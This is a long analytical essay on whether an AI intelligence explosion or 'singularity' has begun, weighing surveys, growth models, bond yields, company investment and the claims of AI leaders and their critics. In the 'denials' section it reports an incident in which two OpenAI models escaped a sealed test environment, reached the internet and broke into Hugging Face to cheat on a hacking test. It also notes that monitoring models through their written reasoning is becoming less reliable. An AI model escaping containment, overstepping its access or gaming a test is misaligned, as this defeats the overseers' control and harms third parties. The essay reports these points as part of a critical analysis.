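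The answers also depend on assumptions that respondents had to make for themselves. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and AI counts as able to do a task only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person is today. Someone who imagines AI that just meets that standard will expect less growth than someone who imagines it becoming a hundred times cheaper. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so two people who assume the same starting point may imagine very different AI by 2050.

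Part of the scale already looks out of date. By November 2026, the best AI systems could complete about half of the METR test tasks that take a person a working week, so AI may have roughly reached the slow scenario's level of programming four years early. Robots are much further behind, and success on tests does not guarantee success on paid jobs. Still, respondents would probably consider slow progress less likely today.

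Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which made little difference, but they had too few AI experts to adjust that group's results.

### Interviews with AI researchers

Growth forecasts provide little evidence about whether AI will speed up AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research on its own.

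Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, so they may know more. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join those companies, and once there they have a financial interest in AI's success.

The counts do not show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They invited 182 people, and 157 did not take part.

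The interviewers' definition also blurred the difference between accelerating and steady progress. They described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth", until the process no longer needs people. But exponential growth can come from rising budgets alone. Someone who expected AI to keep improving at its present rate, with AI doing more of the work, might have agreed with most of the definition without expecting any acceleration.

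### Why growth forecasts run from 0.1% to 30%

Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Some estimates cover American output and others cover productivity or world output, but most of the gap comes from different assumptions about which work AI can do, how quickly institutions will let it do that work, and whether it can make discoveries.

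Near the bottom of the range, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. He thinks AI will learn "easy" tasks, where success is simple to check, but not "hard" ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. He estimates that AI affects only about 5% of output. The economist Anton Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep mastering harder tasks. His scenarios reach growth of 18% a year, more than 200 times Acemoglu's annual figure. AI Frontiers describes the difference as 25-fold because it compares Korinek's annual rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total.

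A simple calculation shows how much the first assumption matters. Suppose AI cuts the cost of some of the economy's work over ten years, and the freed workers and machines move to whatever still needs them.

| Share of work that AI affects | Cost saving on that work | Total output after ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% higher | 0.07% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% higher | 0.6% |
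| 50% | 50% | 33% higher | 2.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 5.3 times as high | 18% |

The first row matches Acemoglu's estimate, and the others are only illustrations. Slow institutions have the same effect as less capable AI, because work that AI could do adds nothing within the decade if hospitals or regulators do not yet allow it. The OECD, which emphasises such obstacles, expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points because it thinks companies will invest to overcome these obstacles.

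Even in the last row, growth returns to its old rate once AI has cut the costs. Growth can stay high only if the third assumption holds and AI also speeds up discovery, so that new savings keep coming.

AI Frontiers suggests a test for each assumption. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses and tradespeople keep theirs, Acemoglu's division between easy and hard tasks looks right. If AI use spreads quickly in health care and other regulated fields, institutions are less of an obstacle than the OECD thinks. If research output starts to grow with computing power instead of with the number of researchers, AI is automating discovery.

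The wage test is the weakest, because laws requiring a licensed nurse could be enough to keep nurses' pay up. In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the sceptics were ahead on all three questions. Since then, AI has solved several famous problems in mathematics. This is evidence that it can make discoveries, but discoveries are unusually easy to check in mathematics.

### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose watching the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation), which should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow, and people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. If enough people held either belief, savings would become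 scarce and borrowers would have to pay more for them.

The standard equation is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is people's impatience, including their yearly risk of death, and g is expected growth in consumption. θ (theta) measures how much people dislike having far more to spend in some years than in others. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction would add about ten percentage points.

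At the end of 2022, the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were making an enormous mistake. They also showed that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. But those records cover only a few decades in countries whose economies move together, and they contain nothing like explosive growth.

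The equation assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. When they are unsure, the test becomes much weaker. The next table uses the same values of ρ and θ, with growth at 2% for ten years and then at either 2% or 30% for the next 20.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

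A bond that pays $1,000 in 30 years is worth very little to someone who will by then be hundreds of times richer. It is worth much more if growth stays slow, so its price mostly reflects that possibility. Low rates on such bonds are therefore strong evidence that investors are not almost certain of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they give it less than a one-in-five chance. Shorter bonds are more sensitive to the chance that explosive growth starts soon. A 20% chance of 30% annual growth starting in five years would raise the ten-year real rate from 3.0% to 4.6%.

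### Real rates in 2026

Real rates have risen a long way since 2022. On 20 August 2026, the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real rate of 2.97%, the highest for that term since October 2001 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). The ten-year real rate was 2.44% in July (Tipswatch, 2026, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*). Rates without the inflation adjustment rose further in the autumn. By 15 October, the ten-year rate was 5.10%, up from 4.70% at the July sale (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). If investors expected the same inflation as in July, the ten-year real rate was then about 2.8%.

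These levels are far below 31%, but the rise since 2022 could reflect a serious belief in explosive growth. If the whole 1.4-point increase in the 30-year rate came from a growing chance that 30% growth will begin in ten years, that chance would be about one in three under the model behind the table. If only a fifth of the increase came from AI, the chance would be about 8%.

Strategists at the bank ING attribute roughly a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth, but they think inflation and government deficits matter more (The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026)). Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, uses figures on American saving and investment to argue that the deficit is overwhelmingly to blame. In August, Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could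 be next risk for markets*, connected the rise to heavy borrowing by both governments and AI companies.

Borrowing by AI companies would raise interest rates even under ordinary rapid progress, because a company that needs $50 billion for data centres competes for savings whether or not its AI will ever improve itself. US Treasury decisions also move rates. When the Treasury announced in August that it would buy back more long-term bonds, the 30-year rate briefly fell by about 0.09 percentage points.

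### Why investors might believe it and rates still not rise

Perhaps few investors have seriously considered explosive growth. Those who have may prefer to buy shares in chip companies, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Chow and colleagues reply that households need not understand AI, because farsighted professional traders would be enough to move prices. But those traders would need enough money to outweigh everyone else, and might have to wait years to be proved right.

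Rates could also stay low if most of the gains went to a small minority, since everyone else would still need to save. Chow and colleagues doubt that this would matter much, because wealthy people's choices have the most influence on bond prices. Rates could stay low, too, if people care mainly about keeping up with others, because then nobody would feel richer or have less reason to save if everyone became ten times richer at once.

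Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". This matters partly because even people who expect to be rich may want to save more for new products that AI makes possible, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods and concern about relative wealth could each break the link between growth and interest rates, but point out that rates would still rise if investors feared extinction.

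Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond markets reacted to 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Unexpectedly, long-term interest rates fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected human-level AI sooner. Fears about AI also pushed rates down one day in October 2026, even though two reports that day showed higher inflation than expected.

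In the simplest model, falling rates mean that investors have come to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, which is a strange response to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. Wealthy people may expect to gain the most and save much of what they gain, workers may save more because they fear for their jobs, or faster growth may make government debt look safer. The data cannot be used to tell which is right. The falling rates suggest that investors take AI seriously, but they also weaken the test, because better prospects for AI might lower rates instead of raising them.

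### What companies' spending implies

Companies that build data centres lose money if they are wrong about AI, so their spending may reveal more about what they expect than their statements do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates how much more productive AI must have become to justify that spending. It uses investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and should total about $2,450 billion from 2024 to 2027.

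They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the $155 billion was just enough to replace it, so the original stock was worth $620 billion. In their model, if productivity rises by a factor m, companies want m times as much equipment, so they have to buy the additional equipment and replace what wears out over the four years. These purchases add up to 1.75m − 0.75 times the original stock. Actual investment is 3.95 times the original stock, so m is about 2.7.

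The 2.7-fold rise applies only to the AI sector, which Wachter and Wachter put at about 3% of the economy. On its own, it would raise American output by about 5% by 2030. They also consider one or two further jumps of the same size. With two, which they call "singularity", output would be 58% higher by 2030, or about 8% extra growth a year. Other economists use the word for much faster, explosive growth. The 25% probability of the two-jump case comes from their assumption of a 50% chance of another jump in each of two years, chosen to represent maximum uncertainty.

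The estimate also depends on the 2027 figure of $1,090 billion, which is Wachter and Wachter's own projection because none of the five companies had given formal guidance. If investment instead stayed at the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the implied rise would be 2.4-fold.

It is harder to tell whether the spending reflects knowledge or shared optimism. These companies see their customers' orders and usage before anyone else does, and some have signed multi-year contracts. But telecommunications companies also had detailed information in the late 1990s, when they laid far more cable than customers turned out to need. Their investment peaked at about 1.5% of American output, while the five companies' forecast spending for 2026 equals 2.4%.

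Competition could also lead companies to invest too much in total, even if none of them is foolish. If five companies each have a one-in-five chance of winning a market worth $1 trillion, each might reasonably spend up to $200 billion. But if two of them think they have an even chance and spend $500 billion each, the group will probably lose money. When Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company, the implied productivity gain ranged from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle, mostly because Oracle started with much less equipment. This range suggests that the result depends on the companies' strategies as well as on the technology.

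Interest rates can stay modest even when investors expect fast growth. In one version of Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, yet the real rate on safe bonds rises by only about half a percentage point. The rise is small because people keep saving in case the boom ends. Investors could therefore expect far faster growth than the economists in the Chicago survey do, without this being obvious from bond prices.

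### Expectations that change, and that change the outcome

Forecasts of AI have moved too much to treat the latest ones as settled. Wachter and Wachter note that the median Metaculus forecast for human-level AI fell from about 2060 to 2028 in four years. In a survey they also cite, 2,778 AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year or so before. The earlier forecasts would have misled anyone who relied on them, even if the forecasters learned a great deal in between.

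Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks. An economist, an AI researcher and an investor may all have become more optimistic after seeing the same METR graph. Treating their three opinions and the graph as separate evidence would count the same measurement four times. Their views add the most information when they draw on something the public cannot see, such as a company's orders or its unreleased models.

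Expectations can also be partly self-fulfilling. Investors who believe in an intelligence explosion pay for more chips and researchers, which makes AI improve faster even if AI contributes little to the research. That progress would then seem to confirm their belief, even though their spending caused it.

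## Why people disagree on whether the threshold has been crossed

Between January and October 2026, the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic each said publicly that the singularity had begun or was close. Economists, academics and industry analysts replied that it had not begun. Both groups were mostly looking at the same evidence. Some of their disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from using "singularity" to mean different things.

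### The declarations

In early January, LaPresse (2026) reported Musk's claim that "we have entered the technological singularity". He compared it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. He also pointed to AI's "exponential" growth through better algorithms, chips and data, but ordinary rapid progress would produce that growth too. The comparison also makes the claim hard to test, because a traveller falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing the event horizon.

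Later that month, AI agents began posting messages to one another on a new social network called Moltbook. According to Fortune (2026), Musk called this "just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. By the summer he was saying that AI was superhuman at many things and that "we are in the Singularity".

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, closed the opening keynote of Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company had debated the line beforehand. Foothills come before the mountain, so Hassabis was not claiming that anyone had crossed a threshold. He told Axios that human-level AI could arrive within four years (*DeepMind CEO*,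 2026). At an event in June, he said people would realise in ten years' time that they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), a prediction that strictly cannot be checked until 2036.

Altman said in a podcast on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A year earlier, in a post titled "The Gentle Singularity", he had described a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this with Kurzweil's version, in which the break would be unmistakable. In Altman's version, people stay in control and daily life still seems normal, so almost any new ability could count as a sign of the singularity, and an uneventful year would not be evidence against it.

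Clark made the most developed argument, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that AI was starting to speed up science and technology as a whole, to the point where people would struggle to keep up. He cited AI's contributions to frontier research, including solutions to long-open mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, drugs in trials that AI had largely designed, and AI systems that run laboratory equipment remotely. He was most struck that one technology lay behind all of these.

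The evidence falls short of the definition. Clark's examples show that AI can take part in frontier science, but he predicted that the general speed-up would come "in the coming years". He also noted that research productivity has fallen for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. We could therefore test his claim directly by checking whether output per researcher has stopped falling in fields well beyond mathematics and software.

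Anthropic's Dario Amodei avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Taken literally, "the AI exponential" is a much weaker claim. But Anthropic also says that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, so his choice of term doesn't reflect a more modest forecast.

### The denials

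Two of the denials came in response to an incident in July. During an internal test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models escaped from their sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test. Altman's podcast came out a few days later.

Brian Jackson of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping was only part of what a singularity would involve. AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". People had given the models their task, and OpenAI could still shut them down. This is a fair reading of the incident, but independence is a poor test of whether AI progress is accelerating. An AI that always obeyed could still design a better successor, and Good hoped his ultraintelligent machine would be docile.

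In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 31 July 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter take two conditions for a singularity from Vinge: a system repeatedly improves itself, and machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. They say today's AI meets neither.

On self-improvement, those who doubt that the threshold has been crossed point out that a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards and had learned nothing. Making a smarter model takes another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips. This is a good argument against a single AI growing smarter as it runs, but not against a chain of fixed models that each help to build the next, which is closer to what Good described. The doubters' stronger argument is that people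 still start and direct every round.

Riemer and Peter say that human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. AI drafts contracts better than nearly anyone but fails at things any child can do, so in their view it makes no sense to ask whether it has surpassed human intelligence. Because AI talks like a person, people imagine a mind catching up with theirs, an illusion Riemer and Peter call "anthropomorphic seduction".

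In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), accepts their premise that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that AI therefore does not need to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, but only to surpass enough of them. For the feedback loop, "enough" would mean the abilities needed for AI research, even if the same system did badly at a child's puzzle.

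Two days after Clark's lecture, Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, joked that superhuman AI is like fusion power, always 20 years away. He thought his 2005 review of Kurzweil had already answered most of the claims made in 2026. In that review, he wrote that people whose lives centre on computers see technology racing ahead, but that progress outside computing had slowed to a crawl. He noted that the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier, and that nothing from recent biotechnology had mattered as much as penicillin or the contraceptive pill. These examples show that decades of very fast progress in computing can leave much of daily life unchanged, though they can't show what the AI of 2026 will do.

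Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the position closest to a middle one in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect society to change only as fast as people and organisations do. They think many AI leaders ignore such bottlenecks, while defenders of existing institutions treat them as fixed. Clinical trials, for example, would hold back drugs that AI discovers quickly, so the three think the useful question is how to make the trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

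Kapoor and colleagues also take the automation of AI research seriously. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work, but they plan to repeat their trials of AI agents on whole research questions as the models improve. If expert reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, that would remove one of the main reasons for doubting a feedback loop.

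Other critics object to the word "singularity." Gary Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that nobody knows what it means and that Altman's post on the gentle singularity never defines it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is best understood as a further stage of it.

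### Which definitions are met

| What "singularity" means | Who uses it | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines begin to speed up their own development | Axios | Probably, at one company at least |
| AI is superhuman at many things | Musk | Yes |
| AI surpasses people at every intellectual activity | Good, for his ultraintelligent machine | No |
| AI repeatedly improves itself and exceeds human intelligence | Riemer and Peter | No, since people still direct each round |
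| AI sets its own goals and sustains itself | Jackson | No |
| AI progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in chips and staff | Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion, roughly | Not known |
| Science as a whole speeds up drastically | Clark | Not shown |
| The economy grows by more than 20% a year | Nordhaus | No |
| Technology irreversibly transforms human life | Kurzweil | No |
| Industry transforms society | Farrell and Shalizi | Yes, long ago |

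A dispute is verbal if both sides would expect the same measurements. Musk and Jackson could agree on every detail of the Hugging Face break-in and on what AI will be able to do next year, and still disagree on whether the threshold has been crossed, because only one of them requires independence. Riemer and Peter's dispute with Altman is also partly verbal.

A dispute is factual, and can't be settled by a definition, if the two sides would expect different measurements. For example, if companies stopped adding chips and researchers, believers in self-sustaining acceleration would expect AI progress to keep speeding up, and sceptics would expect it to slow down. The economy is a simpler case. Neither official growth figures nor Stanford's tracker shows a transformation, and hardly anyone claims otherwise.

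Most of the clear "yes" answers depend on weak definitions of the threshold, which ordinary rapid progress would also satisfy. There is no clear answer under the definitions that would distinguish acceleration from ordinary progress.

### Whether a beginning counts as a crossing

The claim that the singularity "has begun" is partly a forecast, because whether recent events are its beginning depends on what follows. Historians may well date the singularity to 2026 if AI's contributions to science multiply over the next few years. But if those contributions level off once AI has solved the problems that suit it best, the same events will look like a temporary burst of progress.

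Hassabis's version depends on how things look in ten years, so it leaves the outcome open. Musk describes a point of no return, which implies that the outcome is already settled, but nothing he cites supports that. Even if the process has begun, it could still stop if companies ran out of money or chips, or if governments restricted training.

### The laboratory and daily life

Clark and Quiggin published within two days of each other and could both be right, because Clark wrote about discoveries at the frontier of science and Quiggin about cars, medicine and the post. Axios warns that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign their work and people have to learn when to trust the new systems.

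The factual question is how long such a gap would last. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence would remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect many obstacles to shrink only as fast as institutions reform. Drug development would be a good test. If AI cut the time to find a promising drug from years to weeks, but patients still waited about as long as before for an approved treatment, institutions would be setting the pace. If the whole process became several times shorter in many countries, the case for technological determinism would be much stronger.

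### How far a trend can be extended

Pachocki expects, based on internal OpenAI results that outsiders cannot check, that the recent speed of progress could continue until AI systems increasingly drive their own development. His published argument gives mixed support to the idea of a self-sustaining loop. He attributes progress mainly to growing computing power, treats new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way, and says that important ones tend to accompany access to more computing power. He calls automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute".

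If the supply of chips would limit progress even with AI doing nearly all the research, a software intelligence explosion is less likely. Someone can therefore agree with Pachocki that AI will soon build AI and still expect ordinary rapid progress.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for self-improving AI rests on growth assumptions that its leading philosophical defenders have not supported well enough. A comparison in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 conference talk published on Idle Words, suggests what good support might look like. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. They could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions are simple and were fairly well understood. The nearest equivalent for AI is the returns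 to research, r, and most estimates of r have ranges that include values both above and below 1.

People have also been too quick to expect trends to end. In the 2005 review, Quiggin reported that the chip industry's plans covered only two or three more generations, enough for perhaps 100 times as much computing power. The computing power used for the largest AI systems has since grown by far more than that. Kurzweil correctly predicted that the growth would continue, but he expected a new technology based on quantum effects to sustain it, and much of it came from spending instead.

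### Whom to trust

Musk has a poor record of predicting AI timelines. In 2024 he predicted human-level AI by 2025, and when 2025 passed without it, he moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026). His January declaration also came as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Clark spoke about a month before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He is unusually open about his conflict of interest, and describes himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people making it happen.

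Ignoring insiders would be a mistake because they use new systems months before anyone else. Sceptics, like insiders, have their own interests and track records. Kapoor and colleagues used their November post to launch STABL, a non-profit research organisation set up to study bottlenecks. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist John Horgan (2025) recalls debating Kurzweil in 2008 as the token sceptic and treating the idea as a joke. He admits that ChatGPT surprised him.

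New terms can make forecasters' records harder to check. When OpenAI published two pieces about recursive self-improvement on the same day in September, Willison suggested that the term had become the company's "new AGI". A newly named goal has no missed dates yet, so it helps to check what the same people predicted under the old name.

### Alien gods and alien minds

Some descriptions of advanced AI compare it to a god or an alien. The best-known early use of "alien god" among AI researchers referred to evolution. In *An Alien God* (2007), Yudkowsky described how people before Darwin looked at a rabbit's legs and a fox's jaws and inferred a designer. On this account, the maker Darwin found was natural selection, which has no mind and isn't kind. *Evolution As Alien God*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, describes it as tremendously powerful, very stupid, very slow and "utterly uncaring".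 Natural selection also works against itself, shaping rabbits to escape wolves and wolves to catch rabbits.

Yudkowsky's alien was an unintelligent process that happened to produce intelligent animals, but later writers on AI used the image for the machine itself. In The New American's *Ex-Google Exec*, a 2021 article about the predictions of former Google executive Mo Gawdat, the "Alien Computer God" is a machine far more intelligent than the people who built it. Musk has called such a machine "basically a digital god", according to Torres (2026) in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. The aliens can also be numerous and fairly ordinary. After Moltbook appeared, Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, pictured an internet where a person walks in on a hundred thousand of them talking in languages that people do not understand.

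Pachocki's essay describes AI as the intelligent product of a blind process. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed", because training repeats a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and produces a system that nobody planned in detail. At the end, he warns of "an alien intellect exceeding our own". He does not mention Yudkowsky, so the likeness may be a coincidence.

He gives three reasons to think people do not fully understand what they have made. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside a model, as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they cannot fully describe how the whole works. As AI surpasses people at more kinds of tasks, it gets harder to say how capable it is. And OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out, which is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can solve much harder problems without writing out any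 reasoning.

These are good reasons to think that AI is hard to understand, but they do not show that its power has no limit. Nobody can fully explain how a mouse's brain works, yet mice are not powerful. Being hard to understand is also not evidence that progress is accelerating, because models that improved at a steady rate, through larger budgets alone, would become just as puzzling.

Three days after Pachocki's essay, Huxiu published a reply in Chinese, *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us". It objects that people choose the data, the training goal and the optimisation method, and can switch the training off. It also argues that calling a model "grown" shifts responsibility away from the company, and that failing to explain a system is different from failing to control it. That distinction is sound, but Pachocki is mainly worried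 about how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, and choosing the data does not guarantee its behaviour there.

### Religious hope and bids for authority

Many critics think such language reveals where the belief comes from. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat evil, create a purified kingdom and give people glorious new bodies. Kurzweil and Moravec expect that technology will soon overcome the limits of the body, that people will live forever as software in a virtual world, and that the dead will be recreated as simulations. Both kinds of writing treat the outcome as certain.

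Popular accounts follow the same pattern. Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) presents the choice as immortality or extinction. SSRC's *The AI Apocalypse* describes optimists and pessimists as waiting for the same event but expecting opposite results, and calls the superintelligence in the pessimists' story "a quasi-magical entity".

Geraci adds that other cultures tell different stories. In Japan, Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. Huxiu likewise treats fear of a creation that turns on its maker as a Western habit. It recalls a tale from the Chinese classic *Liezi* in which the craftsman Yan Shi takes his lifelike puppet apart to end the danger.

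Geraci's parallels are close, but they fit Kurzweil and Moravec much better than the current debate about AI research. The feedback models and METR's measurements do not involve uploaded minds or the resurrection of the dead, and their numbers do not depend on anyone's hope of living forever.

Others see the forecasts as a bid for authority. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls them "politics masked as predictions". He argues that AI companies present themselves as humanity's guardians by warning of a superintelligence that only they can make safe, and that this role calls for huge investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, people pay less attention to present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. Horgan once found the movement funny but now finds it frightening, because some of the world's richest and most politically connected people have joined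 it.

Calls for regulation from inside the industry complicate O'Sullivan's account. Pachocki wants governments to require safety standards for further development and to coordinate internationally, which is hard to describe as asking for little regulation. Huxiu argues that mandatory standards and outside audits would give the leading companies' position legal protection. But if asking for more regulation and asking for less both count as signs of a bid for power, no position the companies take on regulation could count against the theory.

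Defenders of the forecasts can reply that having a motive to believe something does not make it false. Johannes Kepler studied the planets partly because he thought God had built the heavens on geometry. That belief led him to a wrong theory, in which five regular solids fit between the planets' orbits, but it also helped lead him to laws of planetary motion that astronomers still use. Only observation showed that the theory was wrong and the laws were right. Geraci leaves open whether the predictions he studied are accurate.

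Vinge also considered that he might be wrong. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he imagined that slower progress might give people time to catch up with what they had already discovered and to rewrite a century of bad software, though he feared that humanity's chances of surviving the century might get worse.

Critics' factual claims need checking too. Horgan says there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008, and he treats this as evidence that science has hit limits. But American cancer death rates have fallen by about a third since the early 1990s, although through many modest advances and less smoking rather than one great discovery.

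Motives matter when the only evidence is someone's word. Suppose the head of an AI company would be 90% likely to announce the singularity if it had begun, and 60% likely to announce it if it had not, to attract investors. Someone who gave it a 20% chance before the announcement should raise that to only about 27% afterwards. The motive makes the announcement weaker evidence that the singularity has begun, but it is not evidence that it hasn't. The claim that the danger is imaginary deserves similarly little weight in an article urging China not to slow down.
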